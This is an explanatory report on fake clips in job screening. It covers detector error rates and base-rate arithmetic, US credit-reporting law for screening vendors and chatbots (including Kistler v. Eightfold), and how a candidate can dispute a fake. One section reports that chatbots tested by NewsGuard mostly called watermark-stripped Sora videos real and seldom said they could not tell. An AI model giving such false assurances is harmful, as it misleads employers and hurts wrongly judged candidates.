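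A flag that gives only a percentage and the word "fake" would rarely meet the second requirement. According to anlen and Wojciak, fact-checkers often struggle to interpret such scores and want tools to show which part of the file looks manipulated, what kinds of manipulation the tool can detect, and whether something like background noise made the result unreliable. For the nurse's clip, a useful report would state that the voice appears synthetic between certain seconds, that the picture shows no signs of AI, and that the tool analysed a compressed copy.

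A detector's result can also depend on the form of the file. Cropping an AI-generated image or lowering its resolution changed one detector's result from fake to authentic. Screenshots of AI images and re-recordings of AI audio often cause detection errors.

The evidence on whether detectors treat racial groups equally is mixed. Experts who examined the training data of popular detectors found mostly white faces, and anlen and Wojciak say that the tools were more likely to label media of people who aren't white as fake. Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by skin colour in the images they studied, but the detectors did so badly overall that a difference would have been hard to see. A vendor should be able to show its error rates for different groups before an employer relies on the tool.

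### Asking a chatbot whether a clip is real

A recruiter who doubts a clip is more likely to ask a chatbot than to buy a detector. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots in *AI Fools Itself*, published by NewsGuard in January. They made 20 false videos with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the watermarks left on, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini.

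These failure rates include refusals to answer, though a refusal does much less harm than a false assurance. But only 2.5% to 13% of the tests led a chatbot to say that it couldn't detect AI content. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT does not have this ability. The test included no genuine videos, so it didn't measure how often a chatbot calls a real recording fake.

Lin and colleagues got much better results on political material. GPT-5 missed 18% of fake images and 37% of fake videos. One likely reason is that paid chatbots can search the web, where fact-checkers have often already written about fakes of famous politicians. Nobody has fact-checked a clip of the nurse, so NewsGuard's result is probably the better guide to her case. Searching doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content even after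 the charity had published articles on the same claims.

Newer models may well do better. On the difficult images in *VendorBench-100*, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 28 of 79 fakes and wrongly flagged no genuine images, while Gemini caught 41 and wrongly flagged one. A verdict of "this looks real" from either model would have been poor evidence that an image was genuine.

### How many flags would be right?

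Suppose a company screens 100,000 people and 5,000 have an adverse finding. Suppose also that 50 of those findings (1%) are fake, and that a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. These numbers are illustrative.

The detector would flag 40 of the 50 fakes and about 248 of the 4,950 genuine items. Only about 14% of its flags would be right, and it would miss 10 fakes. As with identity matching, a small error rate produces most of the flags because the tool is looking for something rare.

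In general, if p is the share of findings that are fake, c is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The table repeats the calculation with 20% fakes, and also with the error rates of the best commercial video tool in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which caught 77% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 21% of genuine videos.

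| Fake share of the 5,000 findings | Detector | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right | Fakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustrative | 40 of 50 | about 248 of 4,950 | 14% | 10 |
| 20% | Illustrative | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 4,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 1% | Best video tool | about 39 of 50 | about 1,040 of 4,950 | 4% | about 11 |
| 20% | Best video tool | 770 of 1,000 | 840 of 4,000 | 48% | 230 |

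The same detector's flags can be right 14% or 80% of the time, depending on how common fakes are in the material it checks. Nobody has measured how common fakes are among adverse findings, so no vendor can reliably tell an employer what share of its flags will be right.

A second detector adds less evidence when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If 1% of items were fake and two detectors like the illustrative one made mistakes independently, about 72% of the items they both flagged would be fake. But detectors trained on similar data are likely to fail on the same compressed or filtered clips, so the real figure would be lower. Detectors can also disagree. In a Mexican case that anlen and Wojciak describe, journalists ran an original photo and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, with one detector marking the original as manipulated.

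### When a candidate calls a genuine recording fake

Convincing fakes make it easier for people to deny real recordings, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. WITNESS's experts examined a video of a speech by a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana, who had dismissed it as a deepfake. They confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to present evidence for this, because it is harder to show that nobody manipulated a file than to find a sign that somebody did.

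The best-known experiments concern politicians. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real scandals and then saw the politician's response. Politicians who falsely called the report misinformation gained support when it was in writing, but the claim had little effect when the report was on video.

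This suggests that a candidate could more easily deny a screenshot or a quoted post than a video. But the participants were judging politicians, some of whom they already liked. A recruiter has no such loyalty and usually has other applicants, so a denial, whether true or false, probably works less well in hiring. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, told detectives on the first day that the recording of him was fake, but he still lost his post.

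A detector's flag is stronger evidence when the candidate denies the item, because fakes are probably more common among denied items than among adverse findings in general. Suppose 100 candidates each deny a clip and half are telling the truth. The illustrative detector would flag 40 of the 50 fakes and two or three of the genuine clips, so about 94% of its flags would be right. But 10 of the clips it didn't flag, about 17%, would be fake. An employer that treated "no AI detected" as proof of lying would disbelieve those 10 honest candidates.

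### What an employer can do with a flag

A flag justifies asking for more evidence. The employer could ask the candidate about the clip, ask the screening company for the best copy of the file, and find out who posted it first. For serious accusations, the employment lawyer Tracey Diamond recommends outside experts. She told Dunham that when a text message is disputed, the employer should check whether it appears on both people's phones, including in deleted files.

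A flag alone shouldn't clear the candidate. In the 1% example, an employer that discarded every flagged item would ignore about 248 genuine findings, some of which could matter a lot in a hospital. A flag isn't a reason to reject anyone either. An employer might see one on a candidate's own profile video and suspect applicant fraud when the candidate only used a filter.

An unflagged clip isn't safe to rely on either. The detector can miss a fake made with a generator it wasn't trained on, or one with music in the background. The report shouldn't describe an unflagged clip as "verified", because the employer may then trust it more than if nobody had tested it.

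Better evidence often comes from outside the file. In Eiswert's case, it was the athletic director's voice-cloning subscription. A detector can't find such evidence, and an employer usually can't either, but the employer can at least ask the nurse whether the account is hers.

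## Which screening tools does US credit-reporting law cover?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers a company that searches social media and sells reports on candidates to employers. It usually doesn't cover a recruiter who types a candidate's name into a search engine. A pending lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns match scores built into recruiting software. Whether the FCRA covers general chatbots is unsettled.

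The Act entitles the nurse to see a report before the hospital rejects her over it, but only if the fake clip reached the hospital in a consumer report.

### The definitions

The Act has always covered more than credit. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company with files on 45 million people that recorded their drinking, marital troubles and morals, according to the complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*. The company got most of this from conversations with neighbours.

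The U.S. Code's *Definitions; rules of construction* defines a consumer report as any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected, at least in part, to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act permits. Employment includes promotion, reassignment and retention, so reports on existing employees can count.

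A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to provide consumer reports to third parties, whether for fees or dues or as a nonprofit cooperative.

The definitions are circular, since a report must come from an agency and an agency is a business that furnishes reports. In practice, four questions settle most cases:

- Does someone outside the employer regularly assemble or evaluate the information, usually for a fee?
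- Do they do it in order to supply reports to others?
- Does the information bear on one of the listed traits?
- Will someone use it for a decision the Act covers, such as hiring?

| Tool | Outside supplier? | Purpose | Traits | Decision | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media screening company | Yes | Reporting on candidates | Character, reputation | Hiring or retention | Yes |
| Match score in recruiting software | Disputed | Disputed | Skills and likely success, perhaps personality | Hiring | Unsettled |
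| General chatbot | Yes | Answering any question | Whatever the recruiter asks about | Hiring, if a recruiter uses it that way | Unsettled |
| Recruiter's own search | No | The employer's own use | Any | Hiring | Usually not |

Neither definition requires the information to be true. A report that the nurse mocked a patient bears on her character even though she never did it.

### Social-media screening companies

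Fama and Ferretly easily meet all four parts of the test, because they sell employers reports that bear on candidates' character.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) share enforcement of the Act. In May 2011, after investigating Social Intelligence, which searched social media on behalf of employers, FTC staff wrote to its lawyer that the company was a consumer reporting agency. They closed the inquiry without taking action. A staff letter doesn't bind a court, but this one made it hard for later vendors to argue that public posts were exempt because anyone could read them.

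The FTC treated the people-search site Spokeo as a consumer reporting agency. Spokeo combined addresses, hobbies, photos and social-media accounts into profiles. The FTC alleged that it had marketed these to recruiters with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume" and had not taken reasonable steps to make them accurate. In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use the profiles for hiring, but according to the FTC, it did nothing to stop the recruiters who had already signed up. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in June 2012, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right.

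Thomas Robins separately sued Spokeo over a profile that wrongly described him as married, well off and holding a graduate degree. He was out of work and argued that the errors hurt his chances of finding a job. The Supreme Court considered his case in 2016, but only on whether he had suffered an injury concrete enough for him to sue in federal court.

The Act treats some investigations of existing employees differently. Suppose the hospital already employs the nurse, sees the clip and hires an outside firm to investigate her for misconduct. Under an exclusion in the U.S. Code, the firm's report is generally not a consumer report if it goes only to the employer and a few others, such as regulators. If the hospital then dismisses her, it must give her a summary of the report afterwards but need not give her a copy beforehand. The exclusion also covers investigations of whether employees follow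 the employer's written policies, so an employer might try to use it for routine monitoring of their accounts.

### A recruiter's own search

If a recruiter at the hospital finds the clip on Instagram, the hospital isn't a consumer reporting agency, because it collected the information for its own use and not to furnish reports to third parties. Instagram and the search engine aren't consumer reporting agencies either, because they don't set out to report on job candidates. The FCRA therefore doesn't require the hospital to tell the nurse about the clip if it rejects her.

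Coverage is less clear for an outside recruitment agency that regularly searches for information on candidates and passes it to employers. The Act has an exclusion for firms that match people with jobs, but it applies to reports based on interviews, for example with former colleagues, and requires the candidate's consent. The exclusion may not protect an agency that forwards what it found online.

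### General chatbots

A chatbot's answer about the nurse can closely resemble a consumer report. An AI company outside the hospital assembles information about her, often for a subscription fee, and the answer describes her character to someone deciding whether to hire her. But the company may not have the purpose the law requires, because it built the chatbot to answer questions about anything.

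The closest precedent is probably *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019). Georgia's public health department rejected Lindsay Kidd for a job because a Thomson Reuters database wrongly listed a theft conviction against her. The federal appeals court in New York held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to furnish consumer reports. Kidd lost despite the error because Thomson Reuters had made its customers agree not to use the database for hiring and had taken steps to enforce that.

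AI companies could make the same argument, and under *Kidd* it would probably succeed for an ordinary chatbot. But the ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Act's definition of a report also includes information "expected" to be used for hiring, and AI companies have good reason to expect that recruiters will look people up. No court seems to have ruled on a chatbot yet.

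Google could also argue that the Act doesn't cover a free service such as AI Overviews, because the Act refers to "monetary fees" or dues and the reader pays nothing. By contrast, a company that sold a chatbot feature for researching candidates would look a lot like Spokeo.

### The CFPB's circular on worker scores

Match scores are harder to classify because the employer usually supplies some of the data. The CFPB addressed this in a circular on October 24, 2024, saying that the FCRA often governs background reports and scores that employers get from third parties (Cooley, *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users*, 2024).

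According to a passage quoted in the *Kistler* complaint, a company that supplies scores could be assembling or evaluating information if it draws on sources other than the employer receiving the score, such as public data or its other customers' records. Collecting data on people to train a scoring algorithm could be enough. The law could therefore cover a vendor even if its tool never looked at anything online about the candidate.

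The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and said it would not rely on them while it reviewed them. The withdrawal didn't change the Act, so a court can still adopt the circular's reasoning if the judge finds it convincing, but plaintiffs can no longer present it as the regulator's current view. Courts had already become less likely to defer to the circular because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

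### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the recruiting-software company Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through pages with Eightfold's name in the web address. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection for one of her applications two days later. Neither got an interview.

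Both applied through Eightfold's software, which rates candidates from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. According to the complaint, which draws on an Eightfold engineer's blog post, a language model first compares the job description with the applicant's experience. The software then measures things such as overlapping skills, career progression and similarity to successful employees. It combines these measures into a prediction, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Employers see a ranked list of candidates.

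The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without getting the employers to certify that they would follow the FCRA, so applicants had no chance to see or correct the reports. They don't identify anything false in their own reports. Unlike the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*, a separate case about hiring software, they don't have to prove discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that this could be the first lawsuit to argue that an AI hiring tool breaches the FCRA.

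### Where does the data come from?

Some of the alleged sources are well supported. The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing about analysing "public sources like career sites, job boards, and resume databases", and cites a privacy policy that names LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub. The plaintiffs allege on "information and belief" that Eightfold also gathered the two women's social-media profiles, location data and device activity. That legal phrase means they suspect this but cannot yet show it.

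The privacy policy also refers to inferences about applicants' "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". This is weaker evidence of personality profiling than it seems, because the wording closely follows California's consumer privacy law's definition of personal information, a definition that many companies copy into their policies.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", the National Law Review reports. In a July 2026 brief, it also denied compiling dossiers on applicants from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

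The denial does not rule out that one customer's data influences the scores Eightfold supplies to another. The withdrawn circular would have counted that data as an outside source. Eightfold's claims about a billion profiles may also describe the data it used to train the model. For someone harmed by a fake, it matters most whether the software looks up the individual applicant. A model trained on a billion career histories won't lower the nurse's score because of a false article unless the software finds that article or the employer supplies it.

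### The two sides' arguments

Eightfold moved the case to the federal court in San Francisco (No. 3:26-cv-1768), according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Eightfold's argument about what the Act covers therefore matters more for now than its denial of the facts.

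Eightfold AI argues that it makes software which employers build into their HR systems for internal use, and that the employer evaluates the applicant, much as it would with a spreadsheet. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company's position is that the Act does not cover such software when it analyses information that applicants provide.

A similar argument succeeded in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), decided by the appeals court whose rulings bind the San Francisco judge. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages, licensed software that lenders used to check whether a loan met its criteria. The software wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale (a sale for less than the owner owes on the home) as a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders, not Fannie Mae, used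 the software to assemble and evaluate information. It added that Fannie Mae's purpose was to help lenders sell it loans, not to supply reports.

*Zabriskie* is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs, but they can point to differences. They allege that Eightfold adds its own information to what the employer has, and that its main business is evaluating people for employers. They also argue that the Act's definitions are broad and contain no exemption for AI. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to judging a candidate's qualities. By that standard, a ranking by "likelihood of success" is closer to a consumer report than a list sorted by years of experience.

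National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) identifies two possible defences: the purpose requirement that decided *Kidd*, and an exclusion for reports that contain only the supplier's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. The exclusion seems a poor fit because a résumé mostly describes the applicant's dealings with other employers.

There is also a policy argument that courts should not stretch a 1970 law to cover software. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* calls AI vendors tool builders and says legislators should decide their duties. The plaintiffs reply that Congress already had computers in mind, quoting a 1970 House speech which warned that people's lives could be reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody foresaw automated judgments, but it doesn't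 show that Congress meant to regulate the machine's supplier.

The withdrawn circular may matter most to the claim that Eightfold broke the law wilfully, which the plaintiffs must prove to get fixed damages without showing a specific loss. They argue that published guidance should have warned the company, citing the circular and older FTC warnings. But the CFPB withdrew the circular before every application for which the complaint gives a date. The FTC warnings don't have this problem.

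The case was apparently still undecided in the autumn. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described it as a live test of the theory on October 1, though parts of the article appear to be older. There seem to be no later reports of a ruling.

### What each outcome would mean for someone harmed by a fake

If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the plaintiffs will still have to prove their allegations. If they win, vendors of similar scores would probably have to obtain certifications from employers, and employers would have to get applicants' permission and show them the report before rejecting them. A nurse whose score fell because the software had read a false article could then ask the vendor for her file.

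The score alone wouldn't help her much, since a 2.5 doesn't show whether the software read anything false. The vendor might not even have to show it to her, because the U.S. Code lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks for their file, and a vendor could argue that a match score is one. But the exception doesn't cover the underlying information, so the vendor would still have to disclose the article if it had kept a copy.

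If Eightfold wins only because the Act doesn't cover scores based solely on what applicants and employers supply, little would change for people harmed by fabricated content, because such scores would rarely draw on it. A broader ruling that software suppliers are not consumer reporting agencies, whatever data their products use, would matter much more. An employer could then run an AI agent that searched the web for the nurse, read the false article and ranked her last, and she might have no right to see any of it. Screening companies that now sell reports would also have a reason to sell software instead.

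Either ruling would come from a trial judge, so it would not bind other courts unless an appeals court took up the question. The parties could also settle before a ruling, as Eric Eiswert and his school district did.

The plaintiffs are also suing under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, which covers businesses that collect, compile or communicate information about a person's character or reputation for employers. That wording is broader than the federal Act's "assembling or evaluating", so applicants in California might still have a claim against a company that the federal Act doesn't cover.

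## How can a candidate dispute a fake in the United States?

A candidate who finds a fake in a screening report can make the company that compiled it recheck the item, free of charge and normally within 30 days. The company must delete the item if it is inaccurate or if nobody can verify it. But the employer doesn't have to keep the job open in the meantime.

These rights come from the FCRA, so they apply only if the fake reached the employer in a consumer report. Suppose the hospital bought a report on the nurse from a social-media screening company, and the report includes the impostor's clip. The table shows what the Act requires at each step, with section numbers from title 15 of the U.S. Code.

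| Step | Section | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and consent | 1681b(b)(2) | The hospital tells her that it may get a report, and she agrees in writing | Before it orders the report |
| Copy of the report | 1681b(b)(3) | The hospital sends her the report and a description of her rights | Before it rejects her |
| Notice of rejection | 1681m(a) | The hospital names the agency and explains her right to a free copy and a dispute | After it rejects her; she has 60 days to ask for the copy |
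| Reinvestigation | 1681i(a) | The agency checks the item she disputes | Within 30 days, or 45 in some cases |
| Result | 1681i(a)(6) | The agency sends her the outcome and a revised report | Within 5 business days of finishing |
| Statement of dispute | 1681i(b) | She adds her own short account to the file | If the reinvestigation doesn't settle the matter |

### What she learns before the decision

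The disclosure must be in a document that contains nothing else, but the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* doesn't require it to mention social media, so the nurse could sign it expecting a criminal-record check. That section of the Code also doesn't stop the hospital from turning her down if she refuses to sign.

Receiving a copy of the report is the most useful step for a candidate because it happens while they can still get the job. But for jobs whose safety rules the Transportation Secretary can set, such as long-distance truck driving, an employer that has dealt with a candidate only by mail, phone or computer can reject them before sending the copy, as long as it notifies them within three business days.

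Neither notice has to identify the item that led to the decision. According to MTAS's *Social Media*, a guide for city governments in Tennessee, the final notice includes a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain the specific reason for it. If the report flags an old joke of the nurse's as well as the fake, she'll have to guess which one led to her rejection.

### Is the report accurate if the video exists?

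The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires an agency preparing a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. The duty concerns procedures, so one false item doesn't by itself prove a breach. The agency could also argue that the item isn't false, because it reported that a video exists and the video does exist.

Courts can find a report inaccurate even if it is literally true. In *Dalton v. Capital Associated Industries* (2001), a job applicant's background report wrongly listed a felony conviction. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that a report is inaccurate if it is plainly wrong or "misleading in such a way and to such an extent" that it can be expected to harm the person.

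Careful wording can protect an agency, though. In *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services* (2020), a father applied to coach his son's Little League team, and a search by name alone found a namesake on a state sex-offender registry. The agency warned in its report that only the name matched and that the record might not be the applicant's. The appeals court in Atlanta held that the report was neither false nor misleading.

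Under these two rulings, the answer for the nurse depends on how the agency describes the clip.

| Wording in the report | Accurate? |
|---|---|
| The candidate posted this video | No, because she did not post it |
| This video is on the candidate's Instagram account | No, because the account is not hers |
| An account with the candidate's name, town and employer posted this video | Literally true but probably misleading, because a recruiter will assume the account is hers |
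| An account that may not be the candidate's posted this video, and nobody has tested the recording | Probably yes |

Ferretly attaches profiles to the candidate and Fama puts flagged posts on a timeline, so their reports are probably closest to the second row. The fourth wording would be much fairer, but a cautious hospital might still reject her over it.

A fake on somebody else's account is harder to challenge. A report on Eric Eiswert could truthfully state that a crime page had posted a recording said to be of him, but it would probably be misleading if it left out the later news that the recording was fake.

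### "Objectively and readily verifiable"

Since 2023, some appeals courts have held that an error counts under the Act only if it is "objectively and readily verifiable". In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a man objected that his credit report still showed a student loan that he believed bankruptcy had wiped out. The court in New York held that he could not treat the entry as an inaccuracy because the law on that question was unsettled. The same court explained in *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023) that no special rule applies to legal disputes and that the test is whether someone can readily check the information. The courts in Atlanta and Richmond have since applied this test to companies that supply information to agencies, in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024) and *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025).

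Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a more recent trial-court case, in which a woman's credit report showed a growing debt even though her card issuer had credited the charges back to her. The credit reporting agencies called this a legal dispute. She replied that they could have found the mistake with her billing statements and "simple arithmetic", and the judge let the case continue.

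All these cases are about debts, and no appeals court seems to have applied the test to a deepfake. Whether the nurse opened the account and whether the voice is hers are both objective questions, because each has one factually correct answer. The "readily" part of the test is the problem, because the agency can't see who registered the account and has no billing statement to consult. In Eiswert's case, investigators needed nine months to get into the forger's phone.

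The nurse should therefore base her dispute on things a clerk can check. She could show that the fake account opened the week after she applied, that her real account is years older, or that Instagram removed the fake one for impersonation. An expert's opinion that the voice is synthetic would help too, but the agency may find another expert who disagrees.

### Who can verify a web post?

A reinvestigation usually depends on a furnisher, which is the bank, former employer or other source that supplied the disputed item. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the agency to send the dispute to that source within five business days, with all the relevant information it has received. The source then checks its records.

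The agency's own software collected the nurse's clip from Instagram, so nobody supplied it to the agency. The impostor probably doesn't count as a furnisher, because the agency must send the notice in the manner "established with the person", which implies an existing relationship. Writing to the impostor would also be pointless, because the agency would be asking the person who made the fake to verify it. Instagram has records of the email address and devices behind the account, but platforms generally give such records to outsiders only when a court process requires it.

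That leaves the agency to investigate for itself. The most helpful precedent is *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), in which someone had opened credit cards in a student's name. When she disputed the debts, Trans Union asked the card companies whether its information matched theirs, and it did. The appeals court in Philadelphia held that an agency may have to check the information itself instead of repeating what its source says. This depends on whether the person has warned the agency that the source may be unreliable, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do.

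This reasoning fits the nurse's case well because she has warned the agency that an impostor runs the account, and the harm is a lost job. Just repeating the identity match would probably not be enough, and even Fama's check for signs of a fake account could miss a careful impostor.

The agency must also delete an item that "cannot be verified". This should help the nurse considerably, because she doesn't have to prove that the voice is a clone. If the agency must verify that she said the words, it almost certainly can't, so it must delete the clip. But if it only has to verify that the post exists, it can do so in a minute, and the clip can stay.

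The Act's phrase "item of information" doesn't settle which reading is correct. The first seems better, because the clip is in the report only as evidence of her character. The main objection is that a candidate who did mock a patient could deny it and have a genuine recording deleted. The Act gives agencies some protection against this by letting them end a reinvestigation if they reasonably decide that the dispute is frivolous, including when the candidate hasn't provided enough information to investigate.

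If the agency wrongly keeps the clip, the nurse may have to sue, and a court could require her to show an error that is objectively and readily verifiable. A candidate may therefore have a right to deletion that she can't enforce.

### What happens after the reinvestigation

If the agency deletes the clip, it can't put it back unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. Since the clip has no furnisher, it seems nobody could certify it. The agency must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted information from reappearing. Fama's repeat screening automatically includes profiles from earlier screens, so the deletion should cover the impostor's account as well as the clip. If the impostor posts the clip again from a new account, the agency may treat it as new information, in which case the nurse would need to start another dispute.

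The hospital may not hear about the deletion. The agency has to notify employers that received the report in the past two years, but only if the nurse asks and names them. She can get their names by requesting her file. The U.S. Code entitles her to see the file and the sources of the information in it. Anyone can request their file without waiting for a rejection, but they have to know which agency to ask.

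If the agency keeps the clip, the nurse can add a statement, which the agency can limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. If the agency includes the clip in later reports, it must note that she disputes it and include her statement or a summary. This is better than nothing, but the next employer will still see the accusation.

### Why a successful dispute can come too late

The Act requires the hospital to send the nurse the report before rejecting her, but doesn't set how long it must then wait. MTAS advises giving the person a reasonable opportunity to dispute the report, and notes that employers commonly wait at least five business days. Suppose the hospital sends the report on a Monday and waits five business days, and the nurse disputes the clip the day she receives the report.

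| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The nurse receives the report and disputes the clip |
| 3 (Thursday) | Last day for the agency to use a faster procedure for items it deletes within three business days |
| 7 (Monday) | The hospital can reject her and offer the job to someone else |
| 30 (Wednesday) | The agency's normal deadline |
| 37 (Wednesday) | Last day for the written result, if the agency finished on day 30 |
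| 45 (Thursday) | The extended deadline, if she sent relevant information during the 30 days |

If the agency clears her on day 30, someone else may have had the job for three weeks, and the Act doesn't require the hospital to reopen its decision. Fama's target of one business day would solve the problem if the company met it. It probably would for a clumsy fake, but a convincing one is likely to take the longest.

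She could save time by sending all her evidence with the dispute, because anything relevant that arrives later can give the agency up to 15 more days, unless it has already found the item inaccurate or unverifiable. She should also write to the company that collected the clip, because the hospital may have bought the report from a reseller, which has five business days to decide whether the mistake is its own before it must pass the dispute on.

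Most importantly, she should ask the hospital in writing to wait for the result. The hospital can agree, and it has good reason to if it knows an impostor may be involved.

### What state law adds

California and Colorado laws go further in some respects, but neither state gives a candidate a firm right to have a person reconsider the decision before someone else gets the job.

| Law | Correction | Human review |
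|---|---|---|
| FCRA | The agency must delete what is inaccurate or unverifiable | No right |
| California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act | Much the same | No right |
| California's privacy law and automated-decision rules | A business must correct inaccurate information, with large exceptions | An employer can offer it instead of an opt-out |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

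California's investigative-reporting law mainly gives candidates earlier notice. They can tick a box to ask for a copy of any report, and the employer must send it within three business days of receiving it, even if it doesn't plan to reject them. This could give the nurse several extra days. The law also covers employers that do their own searches, but only for public records such as arrests, convictions and lawsuits, so a recruiter who finds the clip on Instagram doesn't have to show it to her.

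California's rules on automated decisions, which cover hiring, take effect for employers on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). They apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they would not cover a hospital whose recruiter properly reviews the clip. A covered employer must generally let candidates opt out of the automated decision, unless the employer offers an appeal to someone who can change the result or, for some hiring tools, ensures that the tool works and doesn't discriminate.

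The right to correct information comes from the state's general privacy law. A business has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend that by another 45. If the business didn't produce the information and has no documents to support it, the candidate's word may be enough. The nurse would find that standard far easier to meet than the federal one. But the law covers only for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, which leaves out many hospitals, and it exempts data that the FCRA regulates. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that similar limits will also put many automated systems outside the new rules.

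The privacy law also excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person made public, and an impostor's account is meant to create that belief. Once the nurse has reported the impersonation, though, the hospital would find it harder to call that belief reasonable.

### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It exempts health-care providers from many of its duties but not when they hire, so it would cover the nurse's application to a Colorado hospital. The law applies only if the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or classifying the candidate. A "disparaging" flag is a classification, so it would probably count if the hospital relied on it. The law generally doesn't cover software that only summarises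 information for a human reader, or a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

Within 30 days of rejecting the nurse, the hospital would have to describe the role the software played and tell her how to find out what kinds of personal data it used and where the data came from. She could then ask how to correct false information and request a human review. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not simply default to the software's output. For the nurse, that should mean looking at the account and playing the video, not just rereading the screenshot.

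This comes closer to what she needs than anything in the other laws, but the notice can arrive a month after the decision. The hospital has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and could argue that a review isn't reasonable once someone else has started the job. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the violation.

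The correction right may not cover consumer reports, because it operates through Colorado's privacy act, which excludes activities that the FCRA regulates (*C.R.S. Section 6-1-1304*). The new law lifts three other exclusions for correction requests, including the one for employment records, but keeps this one. The nurse would probably have to correct the report through a federal dispute, though she could still ask the hospital for a human review.

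The state's rules could make the notice more useful. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require employers to give specific reasons for a rejection, disclose any score behind it, and identify the personal data behind any inference. The department issued a revised draft on October 6. Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the final version will come too close to the effective date, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. Elon Musk's xAI, which sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, also has 28 days after the final rules to ask a court to block enforcement, according to Epstein Becker Green.

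### Getting the fake taken down

Removing the clip from Instagram won't change a report that the hospital already has, but it can keep the next employer from finding the clip. No general federal law requires a platform to remove an ordinary false video, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The nurse therefore depends mostly on Instagram's own rules.

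An impersonation report is probably her best option. Instagram would only have to decide whether the account is pretending to be her, which it can check against her identity document, and not whether the voice is real. If the clip is on an account that isn't pretending to be her, she would have to rely on the platform's rules about harassment or manipulated media. YouTube has a separate process for requesting the removal of AI-generated content that imitates a person's face or voice.

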